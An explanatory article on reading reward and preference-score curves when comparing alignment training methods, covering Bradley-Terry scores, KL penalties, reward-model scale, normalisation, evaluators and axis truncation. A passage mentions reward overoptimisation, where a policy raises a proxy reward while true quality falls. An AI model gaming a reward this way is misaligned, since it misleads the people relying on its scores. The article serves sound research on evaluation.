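# Reporting and interpreting reward and preference-score curves when comparing alignment training methods

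## What reward and preference-score curves measure

Alignment training adjusts an already fluent language model so that its answers come closer to what people want. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with an older one on a graph that plots a reward or preference score against training iterations, with one curve for each method. Whether the higher curve indicates the better method, as readers tend to assume, depends on what the two axes measure, which varies between papers even when the graphs look similar.

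### From two answers to a curve

Most of these methods start from preference data. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter the shorter blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are stored as one record. The record usually omits how much better A was. Some annotation interfaces ask for a graded judgement, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training.

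A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the learned reward, for a prompt and an answer. It is trained to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones.

The policy is the language model that the alignment method is training. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers measure how far the policy drifts from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the checkpoint (saved copy) from which training started. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline as three steps: train an instruction-following model, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In a typical iteration of the last step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the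 algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The curve plots the average score at each iteration.

For example, suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at −1, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The average reward starts at 0.5. If training raises the probability of A to 90%, the average reaches 1.7, so the curve rises by 1.2. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of answers.

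### The Bradley-Terry model and the missing zero

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. For answers a and b to the same prompt, with rewards r(a) and r(b),

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. As the gap grows, the probability for the higher-reward response approaches 100%. Researchers fit a reward model by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the records, which maximises the probability of the recorded choices.

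Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Take a prompt x and add any constant c(x) to the score of every answer to it:

(r(a) + c(x)) − (r(b) + c(x)) = r(a) − r(b).

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so scores of 102 and 99 for the two sky answers predict the same choices as 2 and −1 and give the same training loss. More data doesn't determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a convergence proof in which the estimate approaches the true reward only "up to an additive constant", even with enough comparisons.

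A learned reward has no natural zero, so researchers have to choose one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifts the scores so that the reference summaries in its data set average 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, does the same for demonstrations written by its paid labelers. A reward of +1 for InstructGPT therefore means one unit above the average for those demonstrations. If a paper doesn't state its zero point, readers can't interpret the sign of a reward.

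Shifting all scores by one constant still leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that a constant that depends only on the prompt preserves every comparison between answers to that prompt but can change comparisons across prompts. This affects the shape of a training curve only when the prompts change. If researchers score every checkpoint on the same prompts, the offsets average to a single number that moves the whole curve up or down. If each iteration draws new prompts, the offsets add noise, and a drift in the mix of prompts could even make the curve rise or fall when the policy hasn't changed.

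### What a gap in reward is worth

Unlike a single reward score, the gap between two scores can be converted into the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 unit corresponds to a 73% chance, 2 units to 88%, and 3 units to 95%. A fourth unit adds only about 3 percentage points, so a reward curve that climbs in a straight line can represent shrinking gains in preference.

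The conversion holds only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted percentages match the choices people make. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes how to check this by grouping pairs of answers by their score gap, counting how often people chose the higher-scoring answer, and comparing that share with the formula's prediction. A good result applies only to the kinds of answers and the range of scores tested, and training can push a policy outside both.

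Applying the sigmoid to a rise in average reward does not give the win rate, even when the reward model is perfect, because the sigmoid of an average differs from the average of the sigmoids. In the sky example, the average reward rose by 1.2 units, and sigmoid(1.2) is 77%. Suppose the trained policy and the reference policy each write one answer and a perfectly calibrated judge chooses between them. Half the time both write the same answer, so each has a 50% chance of winning. In 45% of cases the trained policy writes A and the reference policy writes B, and the trained policy wins 95% of those comparisons. In the remaining 5% it writes B against A and almost always loses. Its overall win rate is 68%.

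The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably annotators choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A small but obvious advantage can produce a large gap, and an important advantage that annotators often miss can produce a small one.

Finally, the Bradley-Terry model may not fit people's preferences. For example, it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the researchers sampled for comparison. In that case, even the gaps between rewards depend partly on how the researchers collected the data.

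### KL divergence

Researchers also need to know how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In the sky example, the reference policy gives the two possible answers, A and B, 50% each, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy scores 0, and a policy that always writes A scores ln 2, about 0.69. A policy that had moved the wrong way, to 10% for A and 90% for B, would also score 0.37, because KL divergence measures how much the answers have changed, not whether they improved. Nobody can sum over every answer a real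 model could write, so researchers estimate the divergence by averaging the log ratio over answers sampled from the trained policy.

Many methods build this quantity into the goal of training, which becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the policy that maximises this expression: it gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Adding a constant c to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every one of these weights by the same factor, e^(c/β), which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The arbitrary zero is therefore harmless to the ideal result of training. It only troubles people who read reward levels off a graph.

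### What researchers put on the axes

| Vertical axis | How researchers obtain it | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Average reward-model score of the policy's answers | Does the policy now write answers that this reward model scores higher? |
| Reward minus KL penalty | The same average, less β times the KL divergence | Is the optimiser making progress on its full objective? |
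| Implicit reward | β times the log ratio of the policy's to the reference policy's probability of an answer | Has this answer become more or less probable than it was under the reference policy? |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons in which a judge picks the policy's answer over a stated opponent's | Does this judge prefer the policy to this opponent? |
| Elo rating | A scale that researchers fit to win rates among several models | How do the models in this pool rank, and how far apart are they? |
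| Pass rate | Share of answers that an automatic check accepts | How often does the policy succeed at tasks of this kind? |

Win rates and Elo ratings are preference scores. A win rate has a fixed midpoint, since 50% means "equally preferred" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and most other papers, but it is meaningless unless the opponent is named. Elo ratings, like learned rewards, have no fixed zero. A pass rate has both a true zero and a maximum. For instance, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and estimates the pass rate from 16 attempts at each problem. This only works for tasks with checkable answers, which excludes requests such as "explain this kindly".

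When a paper plots "reward" without further detail, the curve may or may not have the KL penalty subtracted. In the sky example with β = 0.5, subtracting the penalty lowers the trained policy's reward from 1.7 to about 1.52. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the coefficient is only 0.001 and the divergence typically stays below 100 nats, so the penalty is usually below 0.1 and hardly matters. Two methods with different values of β maximise different quantities, so their penalised curves shouldn't be plotted on the same axis.

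The horizontal axis gets less attention, though it can change the ranking just as easily. There are four common choices.

- **Updates** count how many times the algorithm has changed the policy's parameters. They suit a reader who wants to reproduce one method and needs to know when to stop. Across methods they can mislead, because "one iteration" may cover a single parameter update or several, and batches of any size.
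- **Samples** count the answers that the policy has written or the comparisons that annotators have supplied. This is the axis to use when generation or labelling is the bottleneck. If one method draws eight answers per prompt and another draws one, equal positions on an update axis hide an eightfold difference here.
- **KL divergence** shows how much reward a method obtains for a given amount of drift. The highest reward at each divergence is the method's reward-KL frontier. Position on this axis isn't time, and a policy can move back towards the reference policy late in training.
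- **Compute**, in processor hours or arithmetic operations, shows what a fixed budget buys. Direct preference optimisation needs no sampling from the policy during training, so one of its updates can cost far less than an update in a method that must write and score new answers first.

### Three claims that a curve may support

The most modest claim is that the optimiser raises the score it is meant to raise. A rising learned reward is most of the evidence for this, provided that the reward model stays fixed and the prompts stay comparable. Testing on held-out prompts, which the policy did not see in training, helps to rule out a gain confined to the training prompts. It also helps to repeat the complete training run with different seeds, the random numbers that fix such things as the order of the data, because a single successful run shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

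To claim that one method learns faster than another, researchers have to compare their curves. The vertical axis should show scores from a single evaluator that was not used to train either method, applied to both on the same held-out prompts. The horizontal axis should show the resource that "faster" refers to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for example, uses "slower" to describe progress per nat of KL divergence rather than progress per hour. Both methods also need comparable tuning and several seeds, and the runs have to be long enough to show whether the method that leads early stays ahead.

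A reward curve is only indirect evidence that the resulting model is better aligned, because that claim is about behaviour. According to Lambert, the single reward number has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface in which the annotator made the choice. The learned reward is thus a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward, and a plot of the proxy alone cannot reveal it.

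Evidence that a policy has improved has to come from outside the training score. One check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is to have people compare versions of the policy saved at several points in training. A cheaper check splits the preference data in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimises the policy against one and scores it with the other. The Anthropic researchers do not treat this second check as conclusive, since both reward models may make the same errors.

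Researchers also have to decide what "aligned" means. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* defines it as helpful, honest and harmless, and supplements human preference ratings with separate tests of truthfulness and toxicity. For harmlessness, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports the share of answers that people judge harmless instead of a win rate, because many pairs of answers are equally safe and annotators have no good basis for ranking them. The criterion can also change within a project. The InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They had not written most of the prompts, so even a careful preference rating could miss what the user wanted.

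## Reward curves produced by different reward models

Researchers sometimes train one policy with several reward models and plot the average reward of each run on a single graph. The height of each curve then depends on the reward model as well as the policy. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) report a case in which the worst of four trained models had the highest curve and the best had the lowest.

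### One starting policy, four reward models

Every run started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All runs used the same learning rate, a batch size of 8 and a single pass through the data. They differed only in the reward model, which was Beaver-7B, Ziya-7B, Pythia-6.9B or Starling-7B. Liu and colleagues picked reward models of similar size so that differences in capacity wouldn't confound the comparison.

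Liu and colleagues first measured each reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To relabel them, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better answer four times for each pair, and they dropped the pairs on which it split evenly. In the mixed test set, GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 1,376 of the 4,851 pairs they kept.

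After training, a larger reward model called Starling-34B scored the answers of all four policies. Human annotators and GPT-4 also compared each policy's answers with the chosen answers in the data set.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy, mixed set | Accuracy, helpfulness set | Starling-34B score, mixed set | Starling-34B score, helpfulness set | Human win/tie/lose (%) | GPT-4 win/tie/lose (%) |
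|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 25.4% | −8.5 | −8.6 | 51/24/25 | 56/11/33 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 70.0% | −8.2 | −8.2 | 58/20/22 | 62/8/30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 71.4% | −7.7 | −7.2 | 80/12/8 | 78/0/22 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 79.5% | −7.5 | −7.5 | 80/18/2 | 79/5/16 |

The Beaver run came last in every evaluation, yet it had the highest average reward during training. The Starling-7B run had the lowest.

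The Beaver policy was the worst of those compared, but annotators still preferred its answers to the chosen answers about twice as often as the reverse. The comparisons leave out Alpaca-7B before training, so they don't show whether training with Beaver improved or damaged it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a better reward model produces a better aligned policy. The gap between Beaver and Starling-7B supports this, because human annotators, GPT-4 and Starling-34B all agree on it. The order of the top two policies, Pythia and Starling-7B, is less clear. On the helpfulness set, the Pythia policy scored −7.2 and the Starling-7B policy −7.5, although the Pythia reward model was 8 points less accurate there. Human annotators gave both policies an 80% win rate, and only their loss rates differed. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences this small could come from chance.

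### Inaccuracy or different units?

Liu and colleagues "speculate" that inaccurate reward models caused the inverted order of the curves. Inaccuracy could well explain why the Beaver policy did badly. The Beaver reward model scored the wrong answer higher in about three quarters of the helpfulness pairs, so a policy that learned to raise its Beaver score could become less helpful as its reward curve rose.

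But the curves can appear in the wrong order even when the reward models make no mistakes. Let u stand for the true quality of an answer, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0, and take two invented scorers:

scorer A = 2u + 5

scorer B = 0.5u − 3

Both scorers rank every pair of answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. Suppose training with scorer A raises true quality by 1, and training with scorer B raises it by 3. Run A's reward curve climbs from 5 to 7, and run B's climbs from −3 to −1.5. Run A's curve is higher throughout and rises by more, even though run A produces the worse policy.

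Both runs start from the same policy, so the 8-unit gap between their curves at iteration 0 comes entirely from the difference between the reward models. On any graph that mixes reward models, if curves for the same starting policy begin at different heights, their later heights aren't comparable either.

Reward models can give the same text very different scores. On PKU-Alignment's pages for its Beaver reward model, version 1.0 gives a score of −11.44 to a sample exchange in which the user writes "hello" and the assistant offers to help. Version 2.0 gives the same exchange +1.82. *RewardBench* (2024) ran many public reward models on one evaluation set and found that the scores varied widely in size and distribution and that few models had scores centred on 0.

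The offset is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry model leaves it undetermined. Differences in scale can come from how consistently annotators choose the better answer. Suppose one group of annotators picks the better of two answers 95% of the time, and a less careful group picks it 73% of the time. If a separate reward model fits each group perfectly, both models are calibrated to their own annotators, but the first puts the two answers about 3 units apart and the second puts them about 1 unit apart.

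Scale also affects training itself, which makes "identical hyperparameters" a weaker control than it sounds. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the two invented runs maximise

2u + 5 − 0.1 × KL = 2(u − 0.05 × KL) + 5

0.5u − 3 − 0.1 × KL = 0.5(u − 0.2 × KL) − 3.

Measured in true quality, the penalty per nat of drift is four times as large in run B as in run A. Liu and colleagues report neither the KL coefficient nor any normalisation of the rewards, so the four runs may have been trained under quite different penalties, which no change to the graph can correct.

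The same problem arises when researchers add two rewards within one run. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1 with another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. Normalising the sum let the second reward dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each reward separately avoided this.

### What normalisation can repair

The simplest correction is to subtract the starting policy's score from each curve. This takes almost no work and removes the offset, but it does not change the scale. A fuller correction also divides by the spread of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of reference answers. If the true quality of those answers has a standard deviation of 1, scorer A's scores for them have a standard deviation of 2, and scorer B's have a standard deviation of 0.5.

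| What the graph shows | Run A (true gain 1) | Run B (true gain 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 5 to 7 | −3 to −1.5 |
| Starting score subtracted | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Each run's lowest and highest values set to 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Starting score subtracted, then divided by the spread on reference answers | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |

Only the last row recovers the true gains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses this correction. It runs the initial model on all the training prompts, records the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and applies those constants during training to make the rewards comparable.

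When rewards are normalised for a progress graph, the mean and standard deviation have to stay fixed throughout training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead normalises two auxiliary rewards by subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same to three rewards for generated images before combining them. This is sensible for training, which relies on comparing answers within a batch, but a graph of these normalised rewards couldn't show progress because every batch would average 0. A paper that reports normalised rewards therefore has to specify which answers were used to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

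*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) rescales results within each reward system and compute budget so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The best result in each group therefore gets a 1, however good or bad it is. The rescaled numbers preserve the order of results under one reward system, but accuracy, which the paper also reports where available, is a safer guide for comparing systems.

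Even the best normalisation assumes that the reward models measure the same quality and differ only in offset and scale. Suppose there are two prompts with two possible answers each, and the starting policy writes each answer half the time. A sharp scorer gives the better answer 1 and the worse answer −1 on both prompts. A flat scorer gives 1.1 and 0.9 on the first prompt, and −0.9 and −1.1 on the second. Both scorers always rank the better answer higher, and both have an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so normalisation hardly changes their scores. If the policy learns always to write the better answer, its average rises from 0 to 1 under the sharp scorer but only from 0 to 0.1 under the flat one. The flat scorer's average rises less because most of its spread is between prompts, and the policy can change only the answers.

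Dividing rewards by their spread among answers to the same prompt would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that favours the wrong things. A model that scores long answers higher would still do so after normalisation.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict how fast reward rises

The flat scorer would also slow training. PPO and related algorithms raise the probability of answers that score better than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, the reward provides little signal for each update, even if the scorer ranks them perfectly.

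Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to one prompt. Let V be the average of this variance over the training prompts, measured on the starting policy. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

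V^(−1/3),

with the other terms held constant. For the sharp scorer V is 1, and for the flat scorer it is 0.01, which makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward, the score they treated as the truth. They trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked the starting policy's answers with 59% to 66% accuracy and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model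 raised the gold reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

Across these six models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, these correlations fell to 0.94 and 0.41. Reward variance thus seems to predict the steepness of the training curve well and real improvement much less reliably, although six reward models are a small sample for a correlation.

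This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that convergence speed in their runs did not seem to depend directly on the quality of the reward model. Accuracy still matters, because Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A reward model that looks slow when reward is plotted against epochs can therefore look efficient when it is plotted against KL divergence. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has since added a test that depends on the size of score gaps as well as on the ranking. In this test, a reward model should separate correct answers from incorrect ones by more than it separates correct answers from each other.

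A further experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that reward curves can rank policies wrongly even after normalisation. They trained six starting policies with each of four public reward models. They normalised each model's rewards using its mean and standard deviation on 5,000 answers, ten from the starting policy to each of 500 prompts. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest rise in normalised training reward for all six policies. It never produced the largest rise in gold reward, and for four of the six it produced the smallest. With a Llama-3.2-1B policy, for example, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised the normalised training reward by 0.90 and the gold reward by 0.27, while training with RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised them by 0.74 and 0.32 (averages of three runs). The normalised curves ranked the policies wrongly because RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four reward models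 on the policies' own answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found no consistent link between how high the training reward was and how good the resulting policy was. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions and scored them with separate reward models. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The reward model that produced the best policy gave higher average rewards during training than the most accurate one for relevance and factuality, but lower ones for completeness. The study covers one data set, and its evaluators were only 70% to 78% accurate, so its findings may not hold more widely.

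### A common evaluator

It is better to score all the policies with one evaluator than to compare their training rewards. If the evaluator gives a policy of quality u the score au + b, with a positive, then the scores of two policies differ by a(u₁ − u₂), so the better policy scores higher whatever the values of a and b. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra likewise recommend that researchers studying reward models keep the evaluation fixed when they change the reward model.

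The zero point is still arbitrary, so Starling-34B's scores of −7.5 and −8.5 show only that one policy did better than the other by this measure. The evaluator can also share errors with one of the reward models being compared, which is a real concern in the study by Liu and colleagues. Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained the evaluator on Nectar, a data set of GPT-4's preferences, and warn in *Starling-RM-34B* that it probably shares GPT-4's bias towards longer answers and certain formats. The same team made Starling-7B, which was also trained on Nectar, according to PromptLayer's catalogue entry *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. A policy trained with Starling-7B could therefore score higher because of biases that the two reward models share.

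GPT-4 also relabelled the test pairs and acted as one of the judges, so only the human comparison is independent of its preferences. The human annotators also ranked Beaver last. GPT-4 rated Pythia above a model related to GPT-4 on helpfulness, so any bias toward related models wasn't strong enough to decide every comparison.

Liu and colleagues checked Starling-34B against human scores before relying on it, and found reasonable agreement. But they divided each test set into five parts and compared the averages, which can agree even when scores for individual answers differ. A stricter check would be to test whether the evaluator and the annotators rank whole policies in the same order.

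Win rates also avoid arbitrary units, but only if one judge makes all the comparisons. Using the sigmoid to convert each reward model's score gains into win rates removes the offset but keeps the scale. In the invented example, a gain of 2 units under scorer A becomes 88% and a gain of 1.5 under scorer B becomes 82%, so the worse policy still has the higher win rate. Counting how often the trained policy's answer scores higher than the starting policy's removes the scale too. But if each run improves all its answers by a uniform amount, both win rates are 100% and no longer show the difference between the runs.

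Even with a single judge, how ties are counted can also affect the comparison. The Pythia and Starling-7B policies both won 80% of the human comparisons. These figures become 86% and 89% if each tie counts as half a win, and 91% and 98% if ties are left out. A paper should report all three numbers, as Liu and colleagues do.

The way to fix a graph like theirs is to save checkpoints from each run and score them all on the same held-out prompts, using an evaluator unrelated to any of the four reward models. The graph should also include untrained Alpaca-7B as the common starting point. The original training rewards are still useful for spotting a run that has stalled or become unstable, but each run's rewards should have their own panel and axis.

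## How axis ranges change what readers see

Even when one evaluator scores every policy, readers can come away with the wrong ranking, because the height of a curve on the page depends on the range of the axis. Suppose two training methods start from the same policy, which the evaluator scores at 1.0 on average. Method A raises the score to 1.4 and method B raises it to 2.2. A paper plots them in two panels side by side, with an axis from 0.9 to 1.5 for A and an axis from 0 to 4 for B. Each curve fills a share of its panel's height equal to

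(final score − starting score) / (top of axis − bottom of axis).

| Method | Gain | Share of height on its own axis | Share of height on a shared axis, 0.9 to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 67% | 29% |
| B | 1.2 | 30% | 86% |

B gained three times as much as A, but in the original panels its curve rises less than half as far as A's. On the shared axis, it rises three times as far. The original panels are accurate, and readers can work out both gains from the tick labels.

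*To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) shows algebraically how the axis range changes the apparent size of a gain. On a chart of height L whose axis runs from t to 100, a gain of Δ takes up Δ/(100 − t) × L. Raising t stretches every gain on that axis by the same factor, so the larger gain always looks larger. When two panels have different axes, the factors differ, and the smaller gain can look larger. In an experiment with grouped bar charts, Long and Kay found that cutting off the bottom of a shared axis had little or no effect on how well participants compared or estimated differences.

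Percentage changes are easier to misread when the axis is cut. Suppose one method raises its pass rate from 20% to 40%, an increase of 100%, and another raises its pass rate from 10% to 18%, an increase of 80%. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 5%, the first method's bar becomes 2.3 times as tall and the second's becomes 2.6 times as tall, so the smaller relative improvement looks like the larger one. Long and Kay found that cutting the axis this way very probably impaired judgements of percentage change. The problem does not arise for learned rewards, because they have no true zero and percentage changes in them are therefore meaningless.

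### Experiments on truncated axes

Readers also judge whether a gain is large, and the axis range can distort that judgment even when the curves share an axis. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) measured this judgment in three online experiments.

In the first experiment, 40 people each rated 48 charts. Each chart showed two or three values that rose or fell by 12.5% or 25%, drawn as bars or as a line, on an axis that started at 0, 25% or 50%. Participants rated how different the values were, or how quickly they were changing, on a five-point scale. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points.

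The effect of truncation did not differ significantly between line charts and bar charts. This matters for reward curves because several authorities on graphics exempt line charts from the rule against truncating axes. They argue that truncation distorts bars, which show values by length, but not lines, which show them by position. An experiment of this size could miss a small difference between chart types, but its results do not support the exemption.

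The second experiment, with 32 participants, tested whether marking the cut in the axis helps. Some bars had a visible break near the bottom, and others faded out towards the axis. The overall comparison between designs was borderline (p = 0.05), and follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two designs.

In the third experiment, 25 participants entered the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated its size about equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as more severe when more of the axis was missing. Misreading the labels therefore can't explain the effect. Long and Kay also review earlier experiments in which warnings didn't remove it. Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues (2021) found that truncation misled viewers in five more studies.

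The charts in these three experiments were not about any particular subject, and the participants were not specialists. A researcher who knows that an evaluator's average score often varies by 0.1 between runs may be less impressed by a 0.1 rise that looks steep. Correll and colleagues expect the effect to vary between fields. But a reward graph usually reaches many readers who have never used the evaluator.

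### Why "start at zero" doesn't work for learned reward

Starting every axis at zero, the traditional remedy for truncation, has no meaning for learned reward because the zero is arbitrary. Suppose method A's score rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and method B's from 1.0 to 2.2. If the evaluator's designers add 10 to every score, these gains fill 3% and 10% of the height of an axis from 0 to 12.5. If the designers instead subtract 1 from every score, the same gains fill 32% and 96% of the height of an axis from 0 to 1.25.

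The rule that an axis should include zero is even stranger when scores are negative. On an axis from −9 to 0, the Starling-34B averages in the study by Liu and colleagues would all fall within about a sixth of the height.

Data journalist Chad Skelton, whose guidelines Correll and colleagues quote, recommends starting most line charts at zero but exempts scales with an arbitrary zero, such as temperature. Learned reward also has an arbitrary zero, so a better reference is the starting policy's score on the same evaluator, drawn as a horizontal line across the panel. Economists' index charts similarly show values relative to a chosen baseline. For win rates, the reference line should be at 50%.

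An anchor determines where the axis should start or be centred, but not how far it should extend. Correll and colleagues argue that there is no generally correct answer to how large an effect should look, so whoever draws the graph has to decide which differences matter.

### Scaling the axis to the spread of the data

One way to choose an axis range is to base it on the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual values spread around their average. For fields that already measure effects in standard deviations, Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, recommends a range of at least 1 SD and ideally about 1.5 SD. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 SD big and 0.3 SD small. On a 1.5 SD axis, these differences fill 53% and 20% of the height, so their visual sizes match those labels.

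Witt tested this in five experiments with a total of 71 psychology students, excluding some as outliers. The graphs showed simulated scores for two groups on a memory test that ran from 0 to 100, with an SD of 10. The groups differed by 0 to 0.8 SD. Each data set appeared with three axis ranges: the full 0 to 100, the narrowest range that fitted the data, and a standardised range 1 to 2 SD wide. Students judged 120 graphs four times each and classified each effect as absent, small, medium or big.

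Two of the experiments used line graphs, with 16 and 13 students in the analysis. In the table, bias is how far students over- or underestimated the effect on average. Sensitivity is how closely their answers followed the true effect size across small, medium and big effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Vertical axis | Bias, experiment 4 | Bias, experiment 5 | Sensitivity, experiment 4 | Sensitivity, experiment 5 |
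|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, 0 to 100 | −26% | −15% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Standardised (1.4 SD in experiment 4, 1 SD in experiment 5) | +2% | +6% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Narrowest range | +19% | +12% | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The bar-graph experiments had similar results. Across all five, students judged 86% of the effects on full-range graphs to be absent or small. The exact width of the standardised range made little difference. Even on the best axis, sensitivity was only about half of what perfect judgement would give.

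Applying the rule to reward curves requires choosing which SD to use. Each group in Witt's simulated memory tests had one obvious spread, but evaluator scores vary from prompt to prompt, and the average score also varies from one training run to the next. Suppose that in the opening example the SD is 2.0 over prompts and 0.1 over repeated runs. A range of 1.5 SD over prompts is 3.0 units, and the final gap of 0.8 between the methods fills 27% of it. A range of 1.5 SD over runs is only 0.15 units, so the gap is more than five times the height of the axis.

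Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the gain with the spread over prompts shows how large it is relative to the ordinary variation between answers' scores. Comparing it with the spread over runs indicates whether the gap is likely to reappear if the researchers train both methods again. Size alone doesn't show whether an improvement is repeatable. Witt acknowledges a similar choice in psychology, where researchers must pick the SD that suits the effect they want to emphasise.

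With learned reward, the SD across prompts can also be inflated by each prompt's arbitrary offset, which doesn't reflect any difference in quality. Subtracting A's score from B's on each prompt cancels the offset, so the SD of those differences is a better measure. This follows Witt's advice for experiments in which the same people take part in both conditions. It also helps to state the axis range in SD units in the caption and say which SD was used.

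The field has no agreed standard for how many SDs of reward make a big improvement. Witt's rule was not meant for scales whose SD is unknown or irrelevant to the size of an effect. It gives a consistent way to choose the axis range for reward curves, but a gain that looks big on that range isn't necessarily important.

### Separate, dual and logarithmic axes

Panels like those in the opening example can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Witt notes that many graphing packages set the range as narrowly as the data allow. If the software does this separately for A and B, each curve climbs from the bottom of its panel to the top, and gains of 0.4 and 1.2 look identical. The effect is the same as rescaling each run's scores to a range of 0 to 1.

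When one evaluator supplies all the scores, the panels should share an axis. If the methods start from very different levels, a shared axis may compress each curve into a small part of its panel. Axes that start at different values but cover the same span, such as 0.9 to 2.3 and 5.9 to 7.3, keep the gains comparable. Curves from different reward models need separate axes because their units differ.

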